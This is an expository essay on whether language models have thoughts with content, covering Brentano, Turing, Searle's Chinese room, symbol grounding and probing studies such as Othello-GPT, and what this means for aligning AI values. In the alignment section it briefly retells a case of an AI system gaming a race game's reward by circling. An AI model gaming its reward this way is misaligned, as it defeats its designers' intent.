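# Whether AI Systems Have Thoughts, and What That Means for Aligning Their Values

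## What counts as a thought

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They can answer questions, write software and, when connected to other tools, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Whether language models have thoughts is an open question in philosophy and cognitive science. Some researchers hold that a language model has internal states that are about the world, somewhat as a person's beliefs and wishes are. Others hold that it only puts words in likely orders, and that readers supply all the meaning.

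The dispute matters to AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and conduct match what people value or intend. One obvious proposal is to build systems that value human lives, as people do. But a person who values human lives can think about them. If AI systems cannot think about anything, it is hard to see how they could value anything, and the proposal fails in principle.

### Four uses of the word

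Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a child is drowning in a shallow pond, that nobody else is near, and that the user is wearing new shoes. The chatbot tells the user to wade in at once and shout for help, and says the shoes do not matter. Whether the chatbot had a thought about the child may depend on which of four things "thought" means.

In the most modest sense, a thought is an internal state that is about something and helps explain what its owner does. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a technical term that has no special link to intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the modern discussion to Franz Brentano, who made three claims in 1874. The first is that mental states are directed at something other than themselves. The second is that this object has "intentional inexistence", meaning that it is present in the mental state whether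 or not it exists outside it. The third is that all mental states, and nothing else, have this feature. The second claim explains how a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived. Similarly, the person typing may have invented the child in the pond, but a thought about the child would still be about the child. The third claim is the contentious one here, because if it is true, showing that a state inside a computer is in its own right about a child would show that the computer has a mind.

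The content of a thought is what it represents, for example that a child is in danger. The chatbot has a thought in the modest sense if some pattern of activity inside it represents that the child is in danger and helps produce the reply. Such a pattern could also be wrong, for example if it occurred in response to a message about a child diving for coins.

A richer use of "thought" adds an attitude to the content. One can believe that a child is drowning, fear it, suppose it for the sake of argument or want it, and the content is the same each time. Believing, wanting and intending are propositional attitudes, which are relations between someone and a content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows why the difference matters for safety. The concepts *kill* and *humans* might both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one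 that represents "don't kill humans", so a list of active concepts isn't enough to distinguish them. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system may hold it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. A chatbot continuing a novel and one advising a frightened bystander might both represent a drowning child, but at most the second would have anything like a belief that there is one.

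People also use "thought" for a process, the movement from one idea to the next. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) takes thinking to include the transitions between thoughts as well as the thoughts themselves, and distinguishes two kinds of transition. In inference, the first thought typically supports the second, as when a person moves from the belief that it rained last night to the belief that the ground is wet. In association, one idea merely calls up another. The reply about the pond could come about in either way. The system might infer that wading in is safe because the water is shallow, and base its advice on that. Or talk of drowning children might bring on talk of rescue because the two occur together so often in what people write.

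Finally, a thought can be a conscious episode, such as a flash of alarm at the picture of the child under the water. This is usually called phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like for the thinker to be in that state.

A system could have some of these without the rest. The chatbot might contain a state that represents the child's danger but have no settled attitude, so that rewording the question would reverse its advice. It might have a belief and a goal but arrive at its reply by association. It might also do all of this without feeling anything, since thinking can be entirely nonconscious, as Gottlieb and colleagues assume. In Nautilus' interview *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026), Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher known for his work on animal minds, similarly says that language models can be "cognitively extraordinary" without the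 beginnings of an inner life. He ties felt experience to nervous systems and their large-scale electrical rhythms. This is a condition on feeling, so it leaves open whether a state in a computer can represent a child.

Not everyone accepts that the uses can be separated so cleanly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) mentions theories on which representation depends on felt qualities. Anyone who holds such a theory will deny that a chatbot that feels nothing has states with content.

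### Turing's test

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question of whether machines can think with a game. The mathematician Alan Turing reasoned that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could settle the question, which he found absurd. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman he cannot see, and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. To the objection that a machine that writes sonnets does not think unless it also feels something, Turing replied that nobody observes another person's feelings either, and that people rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He granted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not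 believe that anyone had to solve the mystery before asking whether a machine could pass the test.

Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines have since done better. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025) describes a study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which interrogators took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. Critics replied that five minutes of chat is a short test that can be gamed. The philosopher Ned Block had raised a deeper difficulty in 1981. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to every possible course of a conversation and looks up the next one. It would pass the test, yet it has "the intelligence of a toaster", a line that Grant (2022) quotes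 in lecture slides. If Block is right, two machines can behave identically in conversation when only one of them thinks, so the difference must lie in how each produces its replies.

Scholars disagree about how much Turing meant to claim. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he considered success in the game sufficient for thinking in the everyday sense, but not necessary, since a thinking machine might play badly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) denies that he considered success logically sufficient. On either reading, passing does not settle the pond case, because an interrogator who sees only the reply cannot tell whether a belief, an inference or a feeling lay behind it.

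### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Suppose it receives the words "The child is drowning in the". The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. At this stage, the list for "drowning" contains no information about the words around it.

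The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it, and gives more weight to those that are more relevant. The list for "drowning" can thereby come to carry the information that it is a child who is drowning. A further small network in the same layer refines the result. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far:

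P(next token | all the tokens before it)

"Pond" and "river" should get high values and "aardvark" a very low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds.

A network's weights are numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, and they last only as long as that computation. Chalmers suggests that this distinction matches an older one in philosophy, between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because they hold it even when asleep, while a judgement they are making at this moment is occurrent. In a network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones. If a chatbot has a passing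 thought about the child in the pond, researchers would therefore look for it in the activations.

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, engineers run the network over a huge collection of text, often trillions of words, and have it predict each next token. For example, given Tolstoy's words "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the network should assign a high probability to "way". When a prediction is poor, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved it. The resulting base model continues text very well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In posttraining, engineers train the model further on examples of good replies, and then on people's rankings of alternative replies, so that it comes to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Millière and Buckner (2026)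 explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of thought, or intermediate text, before they answer.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot think because it only predicts words. The inference fails because posttraining optimises the model for other things besides prediction, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favours reproduction, for example, but animals also do other things. Language models are not literally Blockheads either. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for memorising is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

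Still, the way language models are trained gives some reason to doubt that they represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, who think they do, concede that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or to get at the truth. Pretraining rewards plausible continuations of text, and a text-only model gets its information about rainbows and hammers only from words. Experiments are needed to find out whether representing the world helps a model predict text about it, because the training method alone doesn't settle this.

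### The argument against giving AI systems human values

Alignment covers both what a system aims at and how it behaves, and these can differ. The Brookings commentary retells a well-known case in which an AI system that was supposed to win a race learned to collect the game's reward by going in circles. The commentary views this as a failure of instruction, because the system had no purposes of its own and its designers had specified the wrong one.

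A good deal of writing on AI safety starts from a different picture. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that much of the discussion "implicitly assumes that AI systems will have goals and a perspective" on how to reach them. If something stands in the way of AI systems' having either, they add, that may complicate our understanding of what it would take to make such systems safe. One way to turn this worry into an argument is the following reconstruction, which is not any one author's text:

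1. To value human lives, a system needs a motivating state whose content is human lives.
2. Such a state is a thought of the system's own.
3. AI systems have no thoughts.
4. So AI systems cannot value human lives.
5. So alignment cannot consist in giving AI systems human values.

Premise 1 rests on the difference between protecting lives and valuing them. A guard rail on a mountain road protects lives without valuing them. For a system to value human lives, something in it has to be about those lives and move the system to act.

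Premise 2 adds that the aboutness must belong to the system. A sign that warns of children crossing is about children, but only because of the people who put it up and read it. An opponent might say that borrowed aboutness is enough if it steers what the system does. Another way to avoid the premise comes from Chalmers, who suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He is willing to count these as "generalized" propositional attitudes without deciding whether the thermostat has a mind. If attitudes in this undemanding sense can provide the motivation, a system might meet premise 1 without having thoughts in the ordinary sense.

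Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have defended something close to premise 3 for language models. As Gottlieb and colleagues present the argument, a thinker is by and large rational, meaning that its premises mostly support its conclusions. But a language model's premises could only concern patterns among words, and the fact that the word "bananas" is likely to come next is no evidence about bananas. A language model that thought would therefore have to be both rational and not rational, so it does not think. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a bad inference is still an inference, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees it, so a system that reasoned terribly would still be a thinker. That seems right, though it does not show that language models think, and Gottlieb and colleagues do not claim that it does. They suggest that if these systems think at all, they probably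 do so by association alone.

Millière and Buckner observe that Stoljar and Zhang's reasoning also allows for a language model that thinks only about words. Such a model would have thoughts, so premise 3 would be false as stated. But this would do little to help a critic of the five-step argument, because step 4 would still follow from the weaker claim that the model has no thoughts about human lives.

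The argument also depends on "thought" meaning the same thing in premises 2 and 3. In premise 2, a thought is a state with a content and an attitude that moves the system. Evidence that chatbots feel nothing, or that they associate where people infer, concerns other senses of the word. It would support premise 3 only if one also showed that content or motivation depends on feeling or inference.

Step 5 applies only to systems that have no thoughts. Gottlieb and colleagues have doubts about language models, but they suspect that machines can think in principle. Step 5 also rules out only one way of aligning a system. Engineers might still get a system without values to behave as people who value human lives would want, much as they do with guard rails. Unlike a guard rail, though, the system may have to work out what to do in situations its makers did not foresee.

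## Representation of the world inside a language model

The claim that AI systems have no thoughts is easiest to test if "thought" is used in a modest sense that leaves out attitudes, inference and feeling. The answer then depends largely on what makes an internal state about something. Machine learning engineers often call any pattern of activity a representation if it correlates with some feature of the input. By that standard, the chatbot in the pond example obviously represents the drowning child, since its activity differs when the message is about something else. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more, and researchers can test most of their additional requirements experimentally.

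### Four conditions on representation

Naturalistic theories try to explain in physical terms how a state of a brain or machine can stand for something else. Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main ones and match them to research on language models.

One family of theories starts from information. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer reading carries information about the temperature. For the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state r carries the information that p if, given suitable background conditions,

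P(p | r) = 1

so that p is true whenever the state occurs. Some theorists settle for less, for instance that the state makes p more likely. In a network, researchers test for information with a probe, a small classifier that receives only the network's activations and learns to predict some feature of the world from them. If the probe succeeds on examples that played no part in its training, the activations carry information about that feature.

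Jerry Fodor required representations to have causal powers as well as carry information, because a state might carry information that doesn't affect what the system does. Researchers can test for causal powers by changing only a state and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from its supposed content. For example, after the words "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Suppose researchers edit the activations that seem to encode the plural so that they encode the singular. If "apple" becomes more likely than "apples", the model was using that state. Fodor also wanted representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, which is harder to test.

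According to structural theories, internal states can represent things the way a map does. A map represents a region because distances on the paper mirror distances on the ground. A set of internal states could represent colours in the same way if the states for red and orange were closer together than the states for red and green. Researchers can check this by measuring distances between activations. But Millière and Buckner point out that structural correspondences turn up almost everywhere, so a correspondence gives a state content only if the system's success depends on it. Several different things can also share a structure, in which case the structure alone does not determine which of them the states represent.

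Ruth Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it, and that this function depends on what selection favoured the system for in the past. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that occurs when something small, dark and moving crosses their view, and natural selection favoured toads with that state because they caught more flies. For a neural network, the obvious counterpart to natural selection is training.

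History matters because a representation must be able to be wrong, and the other conditions don't guarantee this. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually occurs when a fly passes, but occasionally when a bee does. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. Dretske's formula also rules out error, since no state can carry the information that p when p is false. He therefore tied content to the information a state carried at the end of a learning period, which allows for later errors. Requiring the state to have causal powers doesn't help either, since a cog in a clock moves the hands but can't be mistaken about the time. But if selection gave the frog's state the job of detecting flies, the state fails at that job when a bee sets it off.

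Millière and Buckner suggest that once a theory supplies a standard of correctness, researchers can test for misrepresentation directly. For example, a language model might write a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and shifting those activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is good but not conclusive evidence that a false internal state caused the error. Researchers could in principle run the same test on a chatbot that raised the alarm about a child who was only diving for coins.

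### Othello-GPT

The experiment that most shaped this debate, from 2022, used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc may change colour many times, anyone given only a list of moves has to work out what the board looks like.

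Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The vocabulary of this network, Othello-GPT, had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares start full). It received no rules, no picture of a board, and no indication even that C4 is next to B4. Before training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 93 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent afterwards. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, and trained the network again. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent on games it had never encountered. Othello-GPT is therefore not a Blockhead that looks up stored replies, although legal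 play alone doesn't show what happens inside the network.

The researchers then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to read from the activations whether that square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Probes with one additional layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time when reading from the network's best layer. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong 26.2 per cent of the time. Because a probe is itself trained, it might learn to compute the board from any network that passes the moves along. The gap between 26.2 and 1.7 per cent is evidence that training had put information about the board into the activations, as Dretske's condition requires.

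Testing Fodor's condition required a further experiment. If the probes showed a white disc on E6, for example, the researchers would adjust the activations step by step until the probes showed a black one, repeat the adjustment in the later layers, and let the network finish its computation. Because changing a disc changes which moves are legal, they compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. Across 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The result for impossible boards is stronger evidence, because the network could not have learned which moves go with them from any game in its training data.

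The failure of the linear probes had left some room for doubt, since a more powerful probe may do part of the work itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the trouble lay in the labels. Othello-GPT does not encode squares as black or white in any simple form, but as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. Editing the board also became easier. Each label corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so the researchers could turn an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction:

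new activations = old activations + α × direction for "mine"

Here α controls the size of the addition. The average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10, so a single addition worked about as well as the earlier step-by-step adjustment.

The evidence on structure is suggestive but weaker. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights, the points for neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, which was clearer for trained networks than for random ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. The board features aligned closely, with a reported accuracy of up to 99 per cent in matching positions without paired examples. Networks with different designs had apparently developed similar internal layouts.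 This is the expected result if they all mirrored the board, but they might also have learned the same quirks of the move lists, and a close match does not show that either network uses the features they share. The models also struggled to plan. After training on the full set of random games, they almost never made an illegal move when asked for a single move, but they erred in 2.8 to 6.2 per cent of cases when asked for two in a row.

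After one of Li and colleagues' edits, the model's choice of move depends on a state that normally occurs when the disc on E6 is black, although the disc in the game is white. This state is a false representation of the board, rather than just an unusual state, only if training gave it the function of tracking the board.

### Evidence from language models

Othello-GPT never processed English, but some evidence from ordinary language models resembles the Othello results. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed Llama-2, which was trained only on text, and could read the locations of cities and the dates of events from its activations. When they projected the activations for places onto the probes' directions, the places formed something close to a map of the world.

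Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, explain that a map of this kind may be less impressive than it looks, because statistics about which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography. A probe might therefore find the map in the activations only because it was in the text. They propose calling a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe can read it directly from the input. The model should also be "emergent", meaning that it can't be easily read from the output, as it could be if the task were to report the map. Finally, the network must use it. A network's activations might have two parts, one containing a perfect model of the world and the other containing everything the later layers use. Because there are thousands of activations, some linear probe is likely to find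 a simple fact about the world that plays no role in the computation.

Othello-GPT does well on these tests. The board is not a linear function of the moves, the network outputs moves rather than boards, and the edits change its play. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's main example of a model trained on ordinary writing is from 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network continued reviews negatively when they fixed the neuron at zero and positively when they fixed it at one. The neuron seems to model something about the person behind the text, although it determines only the tone of what comes next.

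More recent methods follow a concept through several steps of a computation. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss work from 2025 in which Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues built "attribution graphs" for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. Each graph traces the intermediate features that lead from a particular prompt to a particular output. When the model wrote poetry, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line leading up to that word. When a question required two separately stored facts, the model combined them to reach the answer. The same core features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and the model used separate mechanisms for each language only at the last stage, when producing the words.

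The multilingual result is the most relevant to the pond example. If a feature occurs whether the message says "child" or "enfant", it doesn't stand for either word. It might still track something the words have in common in people's writing, rather than children. The poetry and combined-facts results show that the model uses intermediate states to get from question to answer. A probe can't establish this because it reads only one state at a time.

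Other methods reduce the risk that researchers find only what they train a probe to find. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations down into a large set of features without any labels. Researchers used them to find thousands of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for particular people or things and some for errors in computer code, and could steer the model's output with such features. In 2026 Karvonen and colleagues trained "activation oracles", language models that take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Goldstein and Levinstein count both methods as partial answers to the worry that probes uncover information the network doesn't use. They are right that the answers are only partial, because an oracle can also report unused information, and researchers still need to intervene on the network to show that it uses what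 the oracle reports.

### A world model or a patchwork

A network that demonstrably uses information about the world may still lack a coherent picture of it. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a working definition that recent research has converged on: a world model is an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. In Othello, that hidden state is the board. The definition does not require a network to predict the results of actions, nor does it specify how the network gets from the board to a move.

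If Othello-GPT always used its internal board to choose a move, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the order was sometimes reversed from around the middle of the game, and more often as the game went on. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may rely on shortcuts. Yet editing the board still changed the moves in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. Later researchers described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is nearly always correct.

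Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether good prediction comes with a grasp of what lies behind the data. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The simulation followed Newton's laws, so the researchers asked whether the network had picked them up. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

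F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions of the force were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

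The same researchers tested networks trained on Othello. They randomly labelled every possible board 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small number of labelled games, and looked at how it labelled new ones. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, and a network that bases its labels on the board should give such games the same label. It should also tend to give different labels to games that end in different boards. A transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.703 for consistency on identical boards, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained transformer scored 0.708. The trained transformer did worse than the untrained one at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

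These scores don't contradict the earlier interventions. Li and colleagues edited the board while the network did the task it was trained on, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured what carried over to a new task. Othello-GPT can use an internal board to choose moves and still fail to use it for other tasks. The training task may also explain at least part of the orbit result. Kepler predicted the paths of planets very accurately without a theory of force, so a network trained only to predict paths may not have needed one either.

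A patchwork of local rules might be good enough for an ordinary case of a child drowning in a pond. A chatbot could represent that the child is in danger, and act on it, without a coherent model of water, lungs and children. The difference would show in cases unlike anything in the training data, where a person would fall back on an understanding of how drowning works and the chatbot might have only local rules that disagree. Some cognitive scientists would deny that even Othello-GPT's board is a world model, because they reserve the term for something a system can use to try out possible futures before it acts. Millière and Buckner find no evidence that Othello-GPT does this, but it learned from random legal moves rather than attempts to win, so its training did little to encourage this.

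### Representing the world or representing text

Whether any of these states represents the world also depends on what training selected it for. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is similar enough to natural selection to give internal states functions. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random while changes to weights are not, since both processes favour some outcomes over others and so create a difference between working properly and malfunctioning.

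The harder problem is which function the states acquire, because predicting text is a task about text. Millière and Buckner accept that this task strongly favors tracking grammar, since a model that fails to track the subject of a sentence will get the verb wrong. But grammar is a feature of language rather than of the world it describes. They report Patrick Butlin's view that predicting the next word seems to be the wrong kind of objective to give a state the function of representing anything outside language. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a means to predicting text. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better if it represented some of the physics.

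Othello shows how hard it is to decide between these views. As Goldstein and Levinstein concede, the rules of the game work rather like a grammar, making some sequences of moves well formed and others not. So the state that goes with a black disc on E6 could have the function of tracking the disc, or only of tracking which moves may come next. Vafa and colleagues found some support for the second reading. When they trained networks to draw the whole board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still implied exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks they tested also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. However, when researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal board, changing one square had the right effect on the set of legal moves, even on boards that no game can reach. That is easier to explain if the network keeps track of squares and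 works out the moves from them. The toad's state is similarly ambiguous, since it might represent flies or just small dark moving things, and the toad would catch flies in either case.

Chatbots are trained further after they learn to predict text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, hold that this posttraining can select for representing the world. When people rank a model's replies partly by whether they are true, training favours internal states that help to produce true replies, and whether a reply about a pond is true depends on the pond. If this is right, a model could represent the world without cameras or a body, and adding a camera would not by itself be enough to make it do so. However, raters don't inspect the pond. They compare replies and approve of what seems accurate to them, so training rewards truth only as far as they can recognise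 it. Raters can judge the advice to wade in at once, so in that case selection for approval and selection for truth favour the same states. But when raters can't tell whether a reply is true, a state may have helped to produce replies that merely sound right, which weakens the case that its function is to represent the world.

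## Original and derived meaning

Readers of a novel can understand the sentence "The child is drowning", but nobody supposes that the novel has a thought about a child. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains a common objection to artificial minds by comparison with a book, whose symbols mean nothing to the book itself. Philosophers call the meaning of a printed sentence derived, because it depends on people who use or interpret the sentence. A state has original meaning if it has meaning in its own right, as a person's belief that a child is drowning seems to.

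A critic can therefore accept that a chatbot has an internal state that tracks whether a child is in danger and steers its advice, and still hold that this state is about a child only for the researchers who found it and the users who read the reply. Editing the state would change the reply even if no one interpreted it. The dispute is over whether the state's meaning depends on interpretation. If it does, the state is not a thought of the system's own.

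### The Chinese room

The best-known form of the objection comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle directed it at a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about simple stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers claimed that a program of this kind literally understood stories, a position Searle called "strong AI".

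Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of the symbols mean. In steps, the argument is:

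1. A program consists of operations on symbols that depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out any such program, including one whose answers match a native speaker's.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing that the person lacks and that could produce understanding.
5. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

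Searle concluded that any aboutness computers seem to have is "solely in the minds" of their programmers and users. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He also allowed that something made of different materials might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he claimed that a program alone could not supply those powers.

The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the person in the room doesn't. The system includes the person, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese, so the system, being part of him, couldn't understand it either. This inference is doubtful, because a part can have properties that the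 whole lacks, as when a person's heart is a pump but the person isn't.

Searle had a better answer for those who say that the person now contains two subsystems, one for each language. He said the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But this assumes that the Chinese subsystem's symbols don't refer to hamburgers, which is what the two sides disagree about. Searle added that if the right input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws the more modest lesson that Searle set the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not.

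A system's symbols might get their meaning from its connection to the world. The robot reply, from Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, this suggestion fits causal theories of reference, on which words refer to things because of causal links with them. Searle pointed out that the reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. However, people can see even though no single nerve cell in their visual system knows where its signals come from.

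A language model is a neural network rather than a rule book, but Searle would not have thought this mattered. He also considered a program that simulated every firing of the nerve cells in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined a man producing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in water pipes. He found it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. Someone with enough time could likewise work through a language model's arithmetic by hand.

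Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that Searle's argument is about understanding, which he doesn't explain. An internal state might have meaning of its own even if the system understood nothing. The man's failure to understand Chinese is therefore weaker evidence against thoughts in the modest sense, which don't require understanding.

### Symbol grounding

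*An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) reports that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the interpretation of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. If a system's symbols connect only with other symbols, nothing in the system connects any of them with what it stands for. Whatever meaning they have must come from people who already know the language.

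Unlike Searle, Harnad thought the problem could be solved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) outlines his proposal. The system first forms "iconic" representations, analogue copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses. It then reduces these to "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. The names of these kinds form a basic vocabulary, which the system can combine to build all other symbols. For example, a system that could pick out people and water by sight might learn the word "lifeguard" from a description. Harnad's diagnosis is still current. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes text as ungrounded, and traces the meaning of "chair" to people's experience of seeing chairs, sitting in them and feeling relief after standing for a long time.

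Harnad's argument was about systems that use discrete symbols, whereas language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. These are less arbitrary than symbols, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. But knowing that two words have similar meanings isn't enough to know what either means. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that language models face a "vector grounding problem" much like the original one.

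But they do not accept Harnad's solution. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog only connects one representation with another, and does not explain how the image comes to be about dogs. They complain that researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and sensations, links among words, shared understanding between speakers, and access to a database of facts. In their view, original meaning requires a link between a representation and the thing in the world it represents.

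### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case with a story. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself.

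Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two people. The cable carries only the form of the messages, and they argue that nobody could recover the speakers' intentions from form alone. They conclude that the octopus cannot learn what the messages mean, and that a language model that learns only from text cannot learn meaning either.

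Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus could not give appropriate answers to questions about objects it has never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. This claim has held up poorly, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note. In their own version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch. If the octopus doesn't fail, the story depends on the intuition that even perfect replies would mean nothing to it.

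Goldstein and Levinstein don't share a strong intuition about this. They point out that the octopus carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what each castaway will say about it, but the story leaves open whether it has an internal state that represents the catapult and influences its replies. It might also form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. As evidence that networks can do something similar, they cite experiments by Shai and colleagues in 2024. The researchers trained transformers on symbols from processes with hidden states, each of which produced the visible symbols with certain probabilities. From the symbols alone, the networks came to encode

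P(hidden state | symbols so far)

and the geometry of their activations matched what the mathematics predicted, even when it was a complicated fractal. A network can therefore learn the structure of a process it has no direct access to. However, different processes can have the same structure. The octopus might work out that one kind of thing on the islands grows on another without anything making its states about coconuts and trees.

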